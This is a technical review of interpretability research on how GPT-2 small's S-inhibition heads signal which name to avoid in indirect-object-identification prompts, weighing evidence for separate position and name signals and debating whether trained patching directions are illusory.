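Finally, the team projected the output of every head and MLP at END onto v_resid. Most of the projections were small, and the S-inhibition heads were the only heads whose projections differed between ABB and BAB prompts. This connects the direction to the four heads. The patching results alone can't do that, because a patch in the residual stream replaces whatever is there regardless of where it came from. The projections also show that the trained direction is active in normal runs, since the heads write different amounts along it for the two name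 orders. The activations of the two kinds of prompt separate clearly along both v_resid and v_grad.

### A repetition, and why no single head is enough

Wu and colleagues, who had developed DAS, repeated the search with the same model and prompt-generating script. Their direction after layer 8 had an interchange accuracy of about 70%, close to the original 74.8%. They disagreed with the 2023 paper on many other points, which makes their agreement on this result more convincing.

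They also trained directions at other points to see where the position signal appears. At the input to layer 8, a single direction reached about 11%. In the combined output of layer 8's attention heads it reached 48%, and after the whole layer about 69%. The attention outputs of later layers gave nothing. Layer 8's heads evidently add much of the signal to a weaker contribution from layer 7, as one would expect, since each of these two layers has two S-inhibition heads.

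Wu and colleagues reported a result that seems at first to contradict a one-dimensional position signal. When they trained a direction in the output of one layer 8 head at a time, interchange accuracy was 0% for every head. Leaving out head 8.6 or 8.10 caused the largest losses, but accuracy with just those two heads stayed below 20%. They concluded that the position information is spread over many heads.

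But a single direction doesn't require a single head. If several heads each move the residual stream at END slightly along the same direction, the name movers respond to the total, and no one head has to be able to reverse the choice. Interchange accuracy is also a strict measure for a single head, since it counts an effect only when the answer changes. In the study by He and colleagues, even replacing a single head's whole output rarely reversed the preference.

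It is harder to explain why heads outside the S-inhibition group helped at all. Wu and colleagues needed more of layer 8 than heads 8.6 and 8.10 to get back to 48%, even though only the S-inhibition heads' projections on v_resid had differed by name order. Perhaps DAS uses any head whose output varies with name order, whether or not the model normally relies on that head.

Wu and colleagues also trained one direction across all 16 tokens before END, after layer 7, and reached only 3%. A low score is expected here even if the earlier tokens carry position information, because heads 7.3 and 7.9 have already copied their information from S2 by that stage, and the patch can influence only the two S-inhibition heads in layer 8. The group also found that head 9.9 takes in more of the position information than any other head in layer 9, which matches its role as a name mover.

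### Splitting a head into rank-one parts

Merullo and colleagues asked which directions the S-inhibition heads can write along and which of those the name movers are built to read. They did not start by looking for a direction that controls the answer.

Two matrices determine what a head copies. The value matrix compresses the residual stream at the attended token into 64 numbers, and the output matrix expands those into the 768 numbers that the head adds at END. Their product, the OV matrix, maps the head's input at the attended token directly to its output at END. The OV matrix is 768 by 768, but its rank is only 64 because everything passes through those 64 numbers.

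Singular value decomposition rewrites any matrix as a sum of rank-one parts, ordered from the largest contribution to the smallest. For an OV matrix there are 64 of them. When the head attends to a token with residual stream x, part i contributes

s_i · (x · u_i) · w_i

where u_i and w_i are fixed unit vectors and s_i is a fixed positive number. The dot product x·u_i is a single number. So all that part i can do is write more or less of one vector, w_i, in a positive or a negative amount. Each part is a ready-made candidate for a message on a line. Merullo and colleagues label the parts by a third number, counting from zero, so 8.10.1 is the second-largest part of head 8.10.

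To see which parts matter to the name movers, they used the composition score, a measure from the 2021 framework by Elhage and colleagues. For a writing matrix W₁ and a reading matrix W₂ it is

CS = ‖W₁W₂‖ / (‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Here W₁ belongs to an S-inhibition head, and W₂ is the product of a name mover's query and key matrices, which determines where the name mover attends. If W₁ is a single rank-one part, s_i and u_i cancel out and the score reduces to ‖w_iW₂‖ / ‖W₂‖. In other words, it depends only on how strongly the name mover responds to the vector that the part writes.

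The score was too noisy to be useful for whole heads, and heads known to interact often scored no higher than random ones. Once the heads were split into parts, one part of each S-inhibition head, or occasionally two, scored far above the rest with name mover 9.9. Part 8.6.2 scored five standard deviations above the average for its head. The corresponding parts of the other two main heads are 8.10.1 and 7.9.6. None of the three is the largest part of its head, so the vector that matters to the name mover isn't the one the head writes most strongly.

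### Removing the parts and turning them up or down

A high composition score shows only that the weights fit together. To test whether the model uses the connection, Merullo and colleagues deleted one part at a time by setting its s_i to zero. They then measured an inhibition score, head 9.9's attention to IO minus its attention to S1. The score ranges from 1 (all attention on IO, the correct name) to −1 (all attention on S1).

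Deleting the part with the highest composition score from one head generally lowered the inhibition score by 7–14%, though each deletion removed only one of 64 parts from one of four heads. Deleting it from head 7.3 had little effect, and that head was also the weakest of the four when Wang and colleagues restored them one by one. Keeping only that part in each of the S-inhibition heads and deleting the rest lowered the inhibition score from about 0.7 to 0.3, which preserves a little over two-fifths of the steering. When the part kept was instead the one that contributes most to each head's output by size, the score fell to 0.04.

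The most direct evidence that one of these vectors carries position comes from a scaling experiment. On 100 prompts with IO first and 100 with S1 first, the researchers replaced the output of head 8.10 with the vector written by 8.10.1, scaled by a multiplier they varied. Lowering the multiplier raised the inhibition score when S1 came first and lowered it when IO came first. Raising the multiplier had the opposite effect. Scaling this one vector therefore steers head 9.9 away from the first name at low multipliers and away from the second at high ones, whichever name is correct.

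The inserted vector came from the weights and was the same for every prompt, apart from the multiplier, so it couldn't contain "Mary", "John" or anything else the head would have read from the sentence. Random heads and parts outside the identified channels didn't have this effect. Inserting this vector gives stronger evidence that order alone is enough to redirect a name mover than patching between prompts does, because the donor's activation always carries some of the donor's content.

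The position signal is "two-valued" only in how the heads use it on IOI prompts. Its value along the direction can be any amount, and the name mover's attention shifts as that amount changes. The heads use just two regions of this range on IOI prompts because there are only two positions to avoid. Merullo and colleagues saw the same pattern in Pythia-160m, which has one S-inhibition head (6.6) with one dominant component. Along that component, prompts in which the first name is the one to avoid fell on one side of zero, prompts in which it is the second fell on the other, and everything else lay near zero. With lists of more than two items, a single component no longer gives full control.

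Position also seems to be separate from the name earlier in the circuit. When Wang and colleagues patched the duplicate token and induction heads from prompts with an altered position signal, the logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads. Using prompts with a different repeated name in the same position produced less than 8% of that drop. Merullo and colleagues traced one of these connections to two parts of duplicate token head 3.0. They could change which name head 9.9 avoided by adding or subtracting the vectors those parts write at one of the names. The signal takes up two dimensions at that stage instead of one.

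### How much of the answer do these parts control?

A change in attention may not change the model's answer, so Merullo and colleagues also patched the S-inhibition channels between pairs of minimally different prompts. The FLDD was 97.5%, which means that on average the patch left the model almost indifferent between the two answers. The interchange accuracy was 35%.

They compare this with the 2023 paper's baseline of −8% and 0%, which is easy to beat because those figures come from replacing the activation of layer 8's MLP, which contributes almost nothing to the task. A fairer comparison is the full residual stream, at 123.6% and 54.8%. The channels found in the weights account for roughly four-fifths of its effect on the logit difference and two-thirds of its changed answers. That is still impressive for vectors that nobody fitted to the model's behaviour, although v_grad does somewhat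 better with one dimension, at 111.5% and 45.1%.

The main reason to take the two lines of work seriously together is that they have different weaknesses. DAS could in principle find a direction that controls the answer in a way the model never uses. The weight analysis isn't open to that form of error, since its vectors come from what the heads write and the name movers read, but it relied on earlier circuit analysis to identify which heads to examine. Both lines of work indicate that one direction can control position regardless of the names, with DAS drawing on the model's behaviour and the weight analysis on its weights.

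### One direction or a few?

Merullo and colleagues compared the effects of their patch with those in the 2023 paper. They did not compare the vectors, so their results don't show whether 8.10.1 writes along a direction close to v_resid. The three main parts also don't all write along one line, because the group could use them as the axes of a three-dimensional space.

This needn't be a problem for the view if "single direction" refers to what the name movers read. Suppose each head writes along its own vector and each vector has a component along v_grad. Those components add up to one number, which shifts the name movers' attention between the two places. Some of what the heads write then has no effect on this choice. There is much less evidence for the stronger claim that the heads all write the same vector. The drop in the inhibition score from 0.7 to 0.3 is also a reason for caution,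 because more than half of the steering disappeared with the parts that the group deleted. Some of the lost steering may have come from the token signal, and some from position information in other parts.

Later work on singular vectors supports the general view that attention heads work along a small number of directions. *Beyond Components* (2025) examines name movers 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 and reports that a head can perform several separate functions, each along its own low-rank directions. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) covers 128 IOI prompts with varying names, templates and objects, and finds that a few singular vectors are usually enough to reconstruct a GPT-2 head's attention. *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (2025) applies the same kind of decomposition to query-key matrices in Llama-70B, a far larger model. These results are compatible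 with a single direction for position, but none of them establishes that there is only one.

Mueller and colleagues came closest to testing the heads' outputs directly. Besides assigning each signal to whole heads, they used DAS to look for it inside the heads' outputs, with 32 dimensions for each signal. For position, this lowered the mean squared error only from 2.45 to 2.20, so a typical error was still about 1.5 logits. Because the search used 32 dimensions, it also couldn't show whether one would have been enough. For the token signal, the error fell more, from 2.82 to 2.08.

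## The view that token identity is a separate signal

If the S-inhibition heads sent only the position to avoid, the model would still answer an ordinary IOI prompt correctly. The case for a separate token signal rests on experiments in which the identity of the repeated name has an effect that its position can't explain. Some of these experiments also suggest that the name reaches the S-inhibition heads through a separate path.

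### Different sources for the two signals

Wang and colleagues patched the duplicate token and induction heads. Altering the position signal did at least 88% as much damage as patching the S-inhibition heads, while changing only the repeated name did less than 8% as much.

Patching an unrelated name into the S-inhibition heads lowers the logit difference by 1.10, but doing so one step earlier has little effect. This is hard to reconcile with a single message such as "avoid John in second place", because the heads that supplied the place would presumably supply the name too.

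The paper doesn't make clear what the 8% is a percentage of, so the limit on what the earlier heads contribute is uncertain. If it refers to the patch with an unrelated name, the limit is 0.09 logits. If it refers to the patch that inverts position, which lowers the logit difference by 4.54, the limit is 0.36 logits, about a third of the token signal's 1.10. In either case, most of the token signal has to come from somewhere else.

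### Copying the name from S2

The token signal probably comes from S2 itself. S2's residual stream starts from the embedding of "John", and the S-inhibition heads attend to S2 more than to anything else, so they could copy the name straight to END. The position signal can't arise this way, because S2's own embedding doesn't indicate where John appeared before. Some head has to get that information by attending to earlier tokens.

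Direct copying would also explain why the 2022 search found no sender for the token signal. Wang and colleagues tested attention heads as possible senders but did not test the embeddings or MLPs. The signal could travel from S2's embedding to the values of the S-inhibition heads without passing through an earlier head.

However, the duplicate token heads do carry the name. When Makelov and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the circuit, the features they found in the first layer's duplicate token heads were almost all for the repeated name, while head 3.0 also had positional features. This makes sense because a head that attends from one "John" to another has the same name to copy. But S2 already holds its own copy of the name, which may be why replacing the copy from these heads had so little effect.

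Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, comes close to testing the copying hypothesis. The study covers six language models, including GPT-2 small, and one of its experiments changes the residual stream at S2 in two ways:

- It adds the difference between the two names. Schiffman measured this by giving the model each name alone after a start token, so it contains nothing about a sentence or a repetition.
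- It adds a fixed vector, the average of whatever else changes at S2 when the sentence repeats the other name. The vector's sign depends on whether the first or the second name is the repeated one.

The measure of success is AUC, here the probability that the model favours the first name more on a prompt where it is the answer than on one where it isn't. An AUC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance and 0 is a complete reversal. Adding both the fixed vector and the name difference brought the AUC below 0.03 in all six models. The AUC ranged from 0.45 to 1 with the fixed vector alone and from 0.31 to 0.98 with the name difference alone. So the plain name at S2 affects the answer, and a fixed marker for first or second place is not a reliable substitute.

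The experiment doesn't show that the S-inhibition heads copy the name, though. In GPT-2 small, it makes the change after layer 5, just before induction head 6.9 uses the name at S2 to find the earlier mention. A different name could make that head attend to a different position and so alter the position signal. A clean test would have to change only the name that the four S-inhibition heads read at S2 and keep the earlier heads' outputs fixed.

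### What inverting position leaves behind

Suppose the S-inhibition heads sent only position information. Their output on a donor prompt that begins "John and Mary" and repeats John would then encode "avoid the first position", but not the name John. Patching that output into "Mary and John … John" should have the same effect as changing the prompt to "Mary and John … Mary", so the model should prefer John as strongly as it had preferred Mary. The logit difference would go from 3.55 to −3.55, an FLDD of 200%.

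The six values from 2022 show how far the model falls short of this, and how much of the gap the name fills.

| What the patch inverts | Logit difference | FLDD |
|---|---|---|
| Position | −0.99 | 128% |
| Position and name | −3.16 | 189% |
| Prediction if position were everything | −3.55 | 200% |

Inverting position alone leaves the model 2.56 logits short of a full reversal. Inverting the name as well recovers 2.17 of those logits, or 85%. This is the best evidence that the name accounts for most of the shortfall, because both patches replace the outputs of the same four heads while the rest of the model processes the same sentence.

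The full residual-stream patch in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* replaced everything that any head had written at END by layer 8, but its FLDD of 123.6% also fell far short of 200%. The donor prompt still repeated John, so any signal to avoid John remained after the patch.

The missing 76 points can't all be attributed to that instruction, because later heads can still read the original S2 directly. For instance, Wang and colleagues found that backup head 9.7 attends to S2 and writes negatively. The slight preference for Mary that comes from outside the S-inhibition heads may also contribute, since 0.39 logits remain in the 2022 data even after the patch inverts both signals.

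Donors that differ in the repeated name can also differ in other properties, such as the gender associated with that name. Makelov and colleagues found that head 7.3, unlike the other heads in the circuit, has a significant number of features for this gender. If the head signaled the gender of the name to avoid, the patching table would include that effect in the token signal whenever the two names differed in gender. The 2.17 logits are therefore the effect of everything that depends on which name is repeated, apart from position.

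### Editing the name and the position separately

A more direct way to test for separate signals is to change one inside an activation and leave the other alone. Makelov and colleagues did this with supervised dictionaries, sets of vectors built from the known properties of each prompt. They used three properties: the IO name, the S name and Pos, which records whether the prompt is ABB or BAB. An activation is then approximately

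activation ≈ average + IO vector + S vector + Pos vector

The S vector for John is the average activation over all prompts that repeat John, minus the average over all prompts. John comes first in some of these prompts and second in others, so position should cancel out. If the activation contained no linear trace of the repeated name, the S vectors would shrink to zero as the number of prompts grew.

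The team used 20,000 prompts to compute these vectors for the queries, keys, values and outputs of all 26 heads in the circuit, and tested them on another 5,000 prompts. To change the repeated name from John to Tom, they subtracted the S vector for John and added the one for Tom. They then checked how often the model predicted the same word after this edit as after a full patch from a real prompt that differed only in that property.

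Agreement was above 80% throughout, but this is much weaker evidence about the name than about position. When the team edited S, the unedited model often agreed with the full patch almost as well as the edited one did, so the edit had little room to improve agreement. This is because the model still chooses Mary when the S-inhibition output carries an unrelated name, with a logit difference of 2.45 in the 2022 table. An accuracy score barely reflects a change of that size, whether or not the edit worked. The same test on logit differences would be more informative.

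The geometry of the vectors is better evidence that the two signals are separable. The team's alternative dictionary gives each name a separate vector for each order, so it can represent a combined message that doesn't split into parts. But wherever an activation contained both properties, the difference between a name's two vectors pointed in much the same direction as the general difference between the ABB and BAB vectors. The separate vectors were therefore mostly equivalent to a name part plus a position part.

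### Fitting each signal to the heads

Mueller and colleagues built the distinction into their benchmark as a causal model, a small program whose output the patched network should match. The variable S_Tok holds the repeated name, and S_Pos holds its position. The program compares each variable with the prompt and applies the team's linear fit to the matches and mismatches. It predicts a logit difference of 2.82 if neither variable changes, 1.29 if only the name changes, −1.19 if only the position changes, and −2.73 if both change.

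The mean squared errors for the different subsets of S-inhibition heads are easiest to read when grouped by the number of heads.

| Heads patched | Position error, range | Position error, mean | Token error, range | Token error, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 5.81–12.03 | 8.26 | 2.80–4.21 | 3.48 |
| Two | 3.00–5.42 | 4.05 | 3.28–5.71 | 4.45 |
| Three | 2.45–3.08 | 2.74 | 6.79–10.20 | 7.98 |

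As more heads are patched, the average error falls for the position variable and rises for the token variable. Patching more heads transfers more of the position signal, as predicted for the position variable. For the token variable, only the name should change, but patching whole heads also transfers the donor's position. No set of whole heads transfers the name without the position, so if the two signals are separate, they must be separated within heads.

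Results from the methods that search inside the heads support this. Besides DAS, the team tried a learned mask over individual dimensions, which has a token error of 2.35, and a mask over principal components (the directions of greatest variation), which has a token error of 2.33. DAS can choose any direction, and its token error is clearly lower, at 2.08. The position errors of all three methods are between 2.20 and 2.24.

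These errors are hard to judge because the benchmark results don't include the error of an unpatched model. A rough estimate is possible if the three kinds of donor (name changed, position changed, both changed) are equally common, so that two-thirds of donors change each variable. An unpatched model would miss the predicted drops of 1.54 logits for the name and 4.01 for position, which would add ⅔ × 1.54² ≈ 1.6 to the token error and ⅔ × 4.01² ≈ 10.7 to the position error. Ordinary variation between prompts would add to both errors.

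Patching head 7.3 alone gives a position error of 12.03. If that is no worse than leaving the model unpatched, variation between prompts must contribute at least 1.3 to the error, and the unpatched model would have a token error of at least 2.9. On these assumptions, the error of 2.82 for head 8.10 could be almost no improvement. The DAS result of 2.08 is a real improvement, since it removes at least half of the 1.6 that a perfect token patch could remove. The benchmark is therefore decent evidence for a name signal spread through parts of several heads, but poor evidence for a dedicated token head.

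### How many dimensions the choice takes up

Schiffman tested how many directions at END are needed to reverse the model's choice of name. One should be enough if the choice depends only on a position signal along one direction. Schiffman looked for directions along which activations vary between prompts and where changes affect the score difference between the two names. The leading directions form a subspace that Schiffman calls an algorithmic core. Reflecting an activation about its mean within the core should reverse the preference, and the causal rank is the number of directions beyond which adding more does not strengthen the reversal.

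For GPT-2 small, the causal rank at END is 7. Schiffman numbers the layers from one, so "layer 9" in this result is the residual stream after layer 8, where the 2023 search found v_resid. Reflecting all seven directions gives an AUC of 0.012, while reflecting only the leading one gives 0.36. Reflecting the single direction tilts the preference the wrong way without fully reversing it, as one would expect if a name signal elsewhere in the activation still opposed the change.

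But a rank above one doesn't show what the other directions represent. The repeated name and its position always change together in these prompts, as in any ordinary IOI prompt. The six extra directions could carry names or further information about position. They could also directly raise or lower the scores of particular names, since the method measures sensitivity on the logits of each prompt's two names.

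The rank also depends on the procedure. In a second analysis, Schiffman used pairs of prompts that differ only in which name they repeat, and required an AUC of 0.10 or less after the reflection. Two directions were then enough at END, and four at S2. Two dimensions leave little room for a separate vector for each of many names, so this result mainly shows how complete a reversal can be without much information about the name.

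After the seven-dimensional core is removed, the AUC is still 0.951, so the model still ranks the names almost perfectly. A weak signal is enough for this because AUC depends on the order of the scores, not their size. The remaining signal could be a name signal spread over many directions, or it could come from the later heads' direct access to S2.

### Is the effect too small, or does it come from elsewhere?

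The token signal is weaker than the position signal, but it isn't negligible. In the 2022 experiment, the odds in favour of Mary fall from about 35:1 to about 12:1 with an unrelated name in the S-inhibition output, and to about 6:1 with the wrong name.

The name movers may well also get the name from some other part of the model, as another reply suggests, but name information that arrives independently of the four heads is the same in every cell of the patching table. It therefore can't make the logit difference fall when the donor's name changes.

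The table does not show what happens to the name after the heads output it. An output that pointed away from "John" could lower John's logit directly, without affecting any name mover's attention. Makelov and colleagues found evidence that at least some of the signal reaches a name mover. They split the queries of head 10.0 into contributions from earlier heads and found that the S-inhibition heads contribute significantly through both their S and their Pos vectors, while the two name movers in layer 9 contribute the IO name. Removing the S information from 10.0's queries changes the logit difference by about 0.5.

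The same analysis helps explain why the token effect is modest. Head 10.0 reduces its attention to the repeated name, but it also reduces its attention to the IO name, which the layer 9 heads have already identified. The two reductions roughly offset each other, so this head in effect distinguishes the names by position alone. Heads 9.6 and 9.9 do not reduce their attention to the IO name in this way, so a signal against John should still favour Mary in those heads.

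Sparse autoencoders can miss the identity of the repeated name (S) even when the name movers' queries contain it. Makelov and colleagues trained autoencoders on these queries, and they seemed to learn only position features for S. In a much wider search on head 10.0, the autoencoders never learned features for more than 22 of the 216 possible S names, although they often learned one for every IO name. The S vectors in these queries are slightly shorter than the IO vectors, and the autoencoders tended to learn the longer ones. As the team subtracted more of the IO vectors from the queries, the autoencoders learned more features for S names.

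## Whether a successful one-dimensional patch shows what the heads normally send

If patching along v_resid changes the model's answer, that doesn't by itself show that the S-inhibition heads normally write the position signal along that direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* also describes a direction in a part of the model that contributes almost nothing to the task, yet patching along it pushes the model towards the wrong name, as if the two names had swapped places.

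A patch along a direction v works only if the donor and recipient have different projections on v and some later part of the model responds to a change along v. A direction that the model uses meets both conditions. But v can also meet them by combining two unrelated directions, one along which the donor and recipient differ and one to which later parts of the model respond, even though patching along either direction alone would fail.

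### A three-neuron example

The 2023 paper shows this with a toy network that takes a number x, computes three hidden values and outputs a number y. The input weights are (1, 0, 1), so the hidden values h1, h2 and h3 are (x, 0, x). The output weights are (0, 2, 1), so y = 0·x + 2·0 + 1·x = x.

Only h3 carries the number to the output. h1 also varies with x, but it is disconnected because its output weight is 0, so setting it to any value leaves the output unchanged. h2 is dormant. It is 0 for every input, so replacing it with its value from another input does nothing, but setting it to a value it never normally takes would change the output. The same definitions apply to directions in a real model, except that "dormant" is a matter of degree, meaning that replacing a dormant direction's value with one from another prompt hardly ever changes the output much.

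Suppose we patch from a donor with x = 5 into a recipient with x = 1 along v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), which lies halfway between h1 and h2.

1. The donor's hidden values are (5, 0, 5) and the recipient's are (1, 0, 1).
2. Their projections on v are 5/√2 and 1/√2, a difference of 4/√2.
3. The patch adds (4/√2)·v = (2, 2, 0) to the recipient, which gives (3, 2, 1).
4. The output is 0·3 + 2·2 + 1·1 = 5.

The network now outputs the donor's number, just as it would if the patch had replaced h3, but h3 is still 1. The difference in h1 has made h2 nonzero, giving a hidden state that no input can produce. Patching h1 alone or h2 alone leaves the output at 1. Patching both as a two-dimensional subspace also leaves it at 1, because the hidden state is then (5, 0, 1), with h2 at its usual 0.

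The effect is strongest when v is an equal mixture of the disconnected and dormant directions. If v makes an angle α with the disconnected direction, the patch changes the activation along the dormant direction in proportion to cos α · sin α, which is largest at 45 degrees.

### A working direction in an MLP that does little

Layer 8's MLP lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, and Wang and colleagues found no significant contribution from it. At each token, it has 3,072 hidden neurons, and an output matrix maps their values to the 768 numbers the MLP adds to the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation are therefore disconnected, meaning that changes along them don't affect the MLP's output.

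The team used DAS to train a direction, v_MLP, in these hidden activations at END, with the same goal as for v_resid. They then split each direction into a readable part, which later components can use, and a remainder. For v_MLP, the readable part is what the output matrix passes on. For the two residual-stream directions, it is what the name movers' queries can pick up. The table gives the FLDD of each patch.

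| What is patched | v_MLP | v_resid | v_grad |
|---|---|---|---|
| The direction | 46.7% | 140.7% | 111.5% |
| Its readable part | 13.5% | 127.5% | 106.5% |
| The remainder | 0% | 13.9% | 2.2% |
| The whole activation at that point | −8% | 123.6% | 123.6% |

Patching along v_MLP lowers the logit difference by about 1.5, a large effect for one dimension of one component. But replacing the MLP's whole activation slightly raises it, so the little that this MLP normally contributes about name order works against the right answer.

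The disconnected part of v_MLP has no effect by itself, but removing it reduces the direction's effect by 71%. The toy network shows the same pattern. The two parts have similar lengths (0.65 and 0.75), and the disconnected part separates ABB from BAB prompts much more clearly. Name order made little difference to the MLP output's projection onto v_grad in normal runs, but a large difference after the patch.

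They also tried the search on an MLP with random weights, scaled so that its output had the usual size. They trained a direction in its hidden activations, patched along it, and added the resulting change in output to the real MLP's output. This direction lowered the logit difference even more than v_MLP did.

A random MLP has learned nothing about names, so the direction's effect must come from the MLP's location in the network. The residual stream entering the MLP already contains the position signal from the S-inhibition heads, and most of that information survives the expansion into 3,072 neurons. The MLP's output matrix can then write along any direction of the residual stream, including the one that the name movers read. By this argument, almost any MLP between a sender and a receiver should contain a direction that seems to carry the signal between them.

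### The same tests in the residual stream

Removing the unreadable part reduces the effect of v_resid by only 9% and that of v_grad by less than 5%. The v_resid result is the informative one, because v_grad comes from the name movers' queries. The comparison with v_MLP is reasonably fair, because the readable part makes up a quarter of the dimensions in both the MLP layer (768 of 3,072) and the residual stream (192 of 768).

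A successful patch in the residual stream is better evidence of what the heads normally send than one in an MLP, because the normal signal has to pass through the residual stream. The S-inhibition heads' output reaches the name movers whatever layer 8's MLP does, so a patch in that MLP adds a second signal to the one the heads already send.

The ICLR 2024 version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* goes further and states that directions at such a bottleneck can't be causal but dormant. That seems too strong, because the misleading patch works in the toy network's hidden layer, which is also a bottleneck. A bottleneck guarantees that the patched vector contains the normal signal, but a patch along the wrong direction can leave that signal in place and add another.

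The team confirmed that the residual stream after layer 8 has no disconnected direction, meaning one that no later component reads. This is stronger evidence that the patch shows what the heads normally send, because the mechanism in the toy network needs such a direction. In GPT-2 small, that mechanism would have to use a direction that later components read only weakly.

The test needed a proxy because the queries of all later heads together cover all 768 dimensions, so any direction would pass if they were all counted. The team counted only the 192 dimensions that the three name movers can read, which leaves out the backup and negative name movers, the later MLPs and the direct route from END's residual stream to the output. The part of v_resid that the test treats as unreadable still has an FLDD of 13.9%, so something other than the three name movers' queries must respond to it.

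A direction can also be readable without being used in normal runs. The 192 dimensions include everything the queries could read, whether or not it varies with name order in those runs. For v_resid, the projections of the heads' outputs provide evidence of use, since only the S-inhibition heads' projections differ with name order. After the output matrix, v_MLP points approximately along v_resid, so both patches reach the name movers by much the same route. The sharpest contrast between them is that the S-inhibition heads use that route in normal runs and the MLP doesn't.

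### The reply from the developers of DAS

In January 2024, Wu and colleagues rejected the word "illusion" for these cases. Activations vary with the input in many directions, and the next matrix generally maps some of that variation to zero. Nearly any direction that describes the data will therefore have a disconnected part, and the same holds for ordinary patching of whole components. On this view, finding v_MLP reveals something about how the network represents information.

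In their main technical argument, they apply the test to h3, the direction in the toy network that both sides regard as correct. Changes perpendicular to the output weights (0, 2, 1) do not affect the output, so h3, which is (0, 0, 1), splits into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a readable part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from 5 into 1 with the readable part alone moves the output only 20% of the way, to 1.8, so the test appears to reject a correct direction.

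The 20% loss arises because the readable part is shorter than a unit vector. Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescales each part to length 1. Rescaling would remove the loss, although they say it would increase it. At length 1, the readable part adds (0, 1.6, 0.8) to the recipient, giving (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, so the full effect is preserved.

That doesn't fix the test in the toy network, though, because the output depends on a single direction. The readable part of every direction, once rescaled, is the same vector, so the misleading direction also scores 5 and passes the test. In the MLP, the output matrix passes on 768 dimensions, so different directions have different readable parts and the test can give them different scores.

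A deeper objection, which the 2023 paper acknowledges in an appendix, is that calling a direction "illusory" or real depends on treating the original neurons as the proper units. If we rotate the toy network's hidden layer so that the "illusory" direction (1/√2, 1/√2, 0) becomes one of its axes, that direction becomes the real one. Its hidden value is x/√2 and its output weight is √2, so it carries x to the output. Of the other two axes, one varies but doesn't affect the output, and the other has a nonzero output weight but never varies.

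The paper replies that the equivalent rotation in GPT-2 would have to mix an MLP's neurons with the residual stream, and that different kinds of component have different functions. It also considers whether the MLP holds two real position signals that cancel out. The experiments don't strictly rule this out, but the results with random weights make it implausible, because an MLP that never learned the task would have to contain the same cancelling pair.

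Wu and colleagues also consider the MLP evidence weak. Patching along v_MLP makes the model predict the wrong name on only 4.2% of prompts, in a task it gets right 91.6% of the time, and they interpret this as a failure to find any structure. Their own search in the MLP also reached 4%. But the same standard would also rule out components that matter, such as the two S-inhibition heads in layer 8, which each scored 0% in their own test.

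Their argument is stronger for a second experiment in the 2023 paper, which trained directions to change facts that the larger GPT-2 XL recalls, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. Each direction was trained on one pair of facts and only had to reproduce the donor's answer for that pair, so its success is poor evidence about a general variable.

There seems to be no direct answer to the reply. The ICLR version lists Atticus Geiger, who also co-wrote the reply, as a co-author, but its main text still uses the term "illusion" and doesn't discuss the toy calculation. The disagreement matters less for the S-inhibition heads than the titles suggest, because both groups found a strong position direction in the residual stream and a weak one in the MLP, and neither concludes that the name movers normally get the position to avoid from the MLP.

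Later work from Stanford, which shares another author with the reply, also addresses this concern. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show that several common interventions, including DAS, often produce activations unlike any the model produces by itself. They consider this harmless when later layers ignore the difference, and harmful when it activates a pathway that is inactive in normal runs. An unnatural activation doesn't undermine the claim that v_MLP can steer the model, but it is a serious objection to the claim that v_MLP carries position in an ordinary sentence.

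As a remedy, Grant and colleagues also propose an extra training term that pulls each patched activation towards the average of natural activations with the intended values. On a 7-billion-parameter model, a small weight on this term brought patched activations closer to natural ones without lowering interchange accuracy. They caution that the term reduces the risk of hidden pathways but can't rule them out.

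### Why trained patches can overshoot

Patching v_resid gives an FLDD of 140.7%, and patching the trained 100-dimensional subspace gives 190%. Both exceed the 123.6% from replacing the whole residual stream with one that the model itself produced.

Opposition from the dimensions left out of the patch could explain this, but geometry suggests another reason. Suppose the donor's activation minus the recipient's is (4, 3), and the name movers respond only to the second number. Replacing the whole activation changes that number by 3. A patch along (1, 2)/√5, which lies halfway in angle between (4, 3) and (0, 1), changes it by 4, because the difference has a projection of 10/√5 on this direction and the patch therefore adds (2, 4). The extra 1 comes from variation in the first number, to which the name movers don't respond. DAS will tend to find such directions where they exist.

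Patching along (0, 1), the direction the name movers read, adds (0, 3) and gives exactly the natural change. v_grad approximates such a direction, which is a good reason to trust it more than v_resid as an estimate of how much one dimension normally carries.

The 2023 paper tests the larger subspace by splitting each of its 100 basis vectors into a part that head 9.9's queries can read and a part they can't, then patching all 200 resulting dimensions together. Both parts then take the donor's values, so unreadable variation can no longer affect a readable direction. In the two-number example, patching both numbers brings the change back to 3. FLDD stayed high in the residual stream, at 200%, but fell from 62% to 17% for the equivalent patch in layer 8's MLP.

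So the overshoot in the residual stream doesn't come from variation that head 9.9 can't read. It may come from mixing within the part the head can read, or from leaving out dimensions that oppose the change, and neither would be evidence against a position signal.

### Information that is present but unused

Showing that an activation differs between ABB and BAB prompts has the opposite weakness, because the model may not use the difference. For example, Pythia-160M, a small model with public checkpoints from throughout its training, drops below chance accuracy on IOI early in training and then recovers. *Detection Without Suppression* (2026) reports that during this dip a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, can tell with 99% accuracy at S2 whether the name is a repeat, while the model's accuracy on IOI is 41%. The probe already reaches about 89% on the model's random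 initial weights, so most of what it detects does not come from the model's training.

In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) examined the same dip. They found that at its low point, the head that later suppresses the repeated name puts less than 1% of its attention on S2, although the information is available there.

Their patches at S2 also show why a random control is useful. At the low point, replacing the activations at S2 with those from a prompt with a different name in that position raised the logit difference by 0.95, and replacing them with random vectors of the same length raised it by 0.92. In the fully trained model, both replacements lowered it by about 4.1. The effects evidently came from destroying the state at S2, regardless of what the donor contained. These experiments concern repetition in another model, so they don't weaken the case for v_resid, but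 they show why neither decoding nor patching is enough alone.

### What a patch has to pass

A patch counts as evidence about the normal signal if it meets these conditions:

- It works on names and templates that played no part in finding the direction.
- Most of its effect survives when the experimenter removes the part that later components can't read.
- Replacing the whole activation changes the answer in the same way, and by at least as much.
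- In unpatched runs, the supposed senders write different amounts along the direction when the signal differs.
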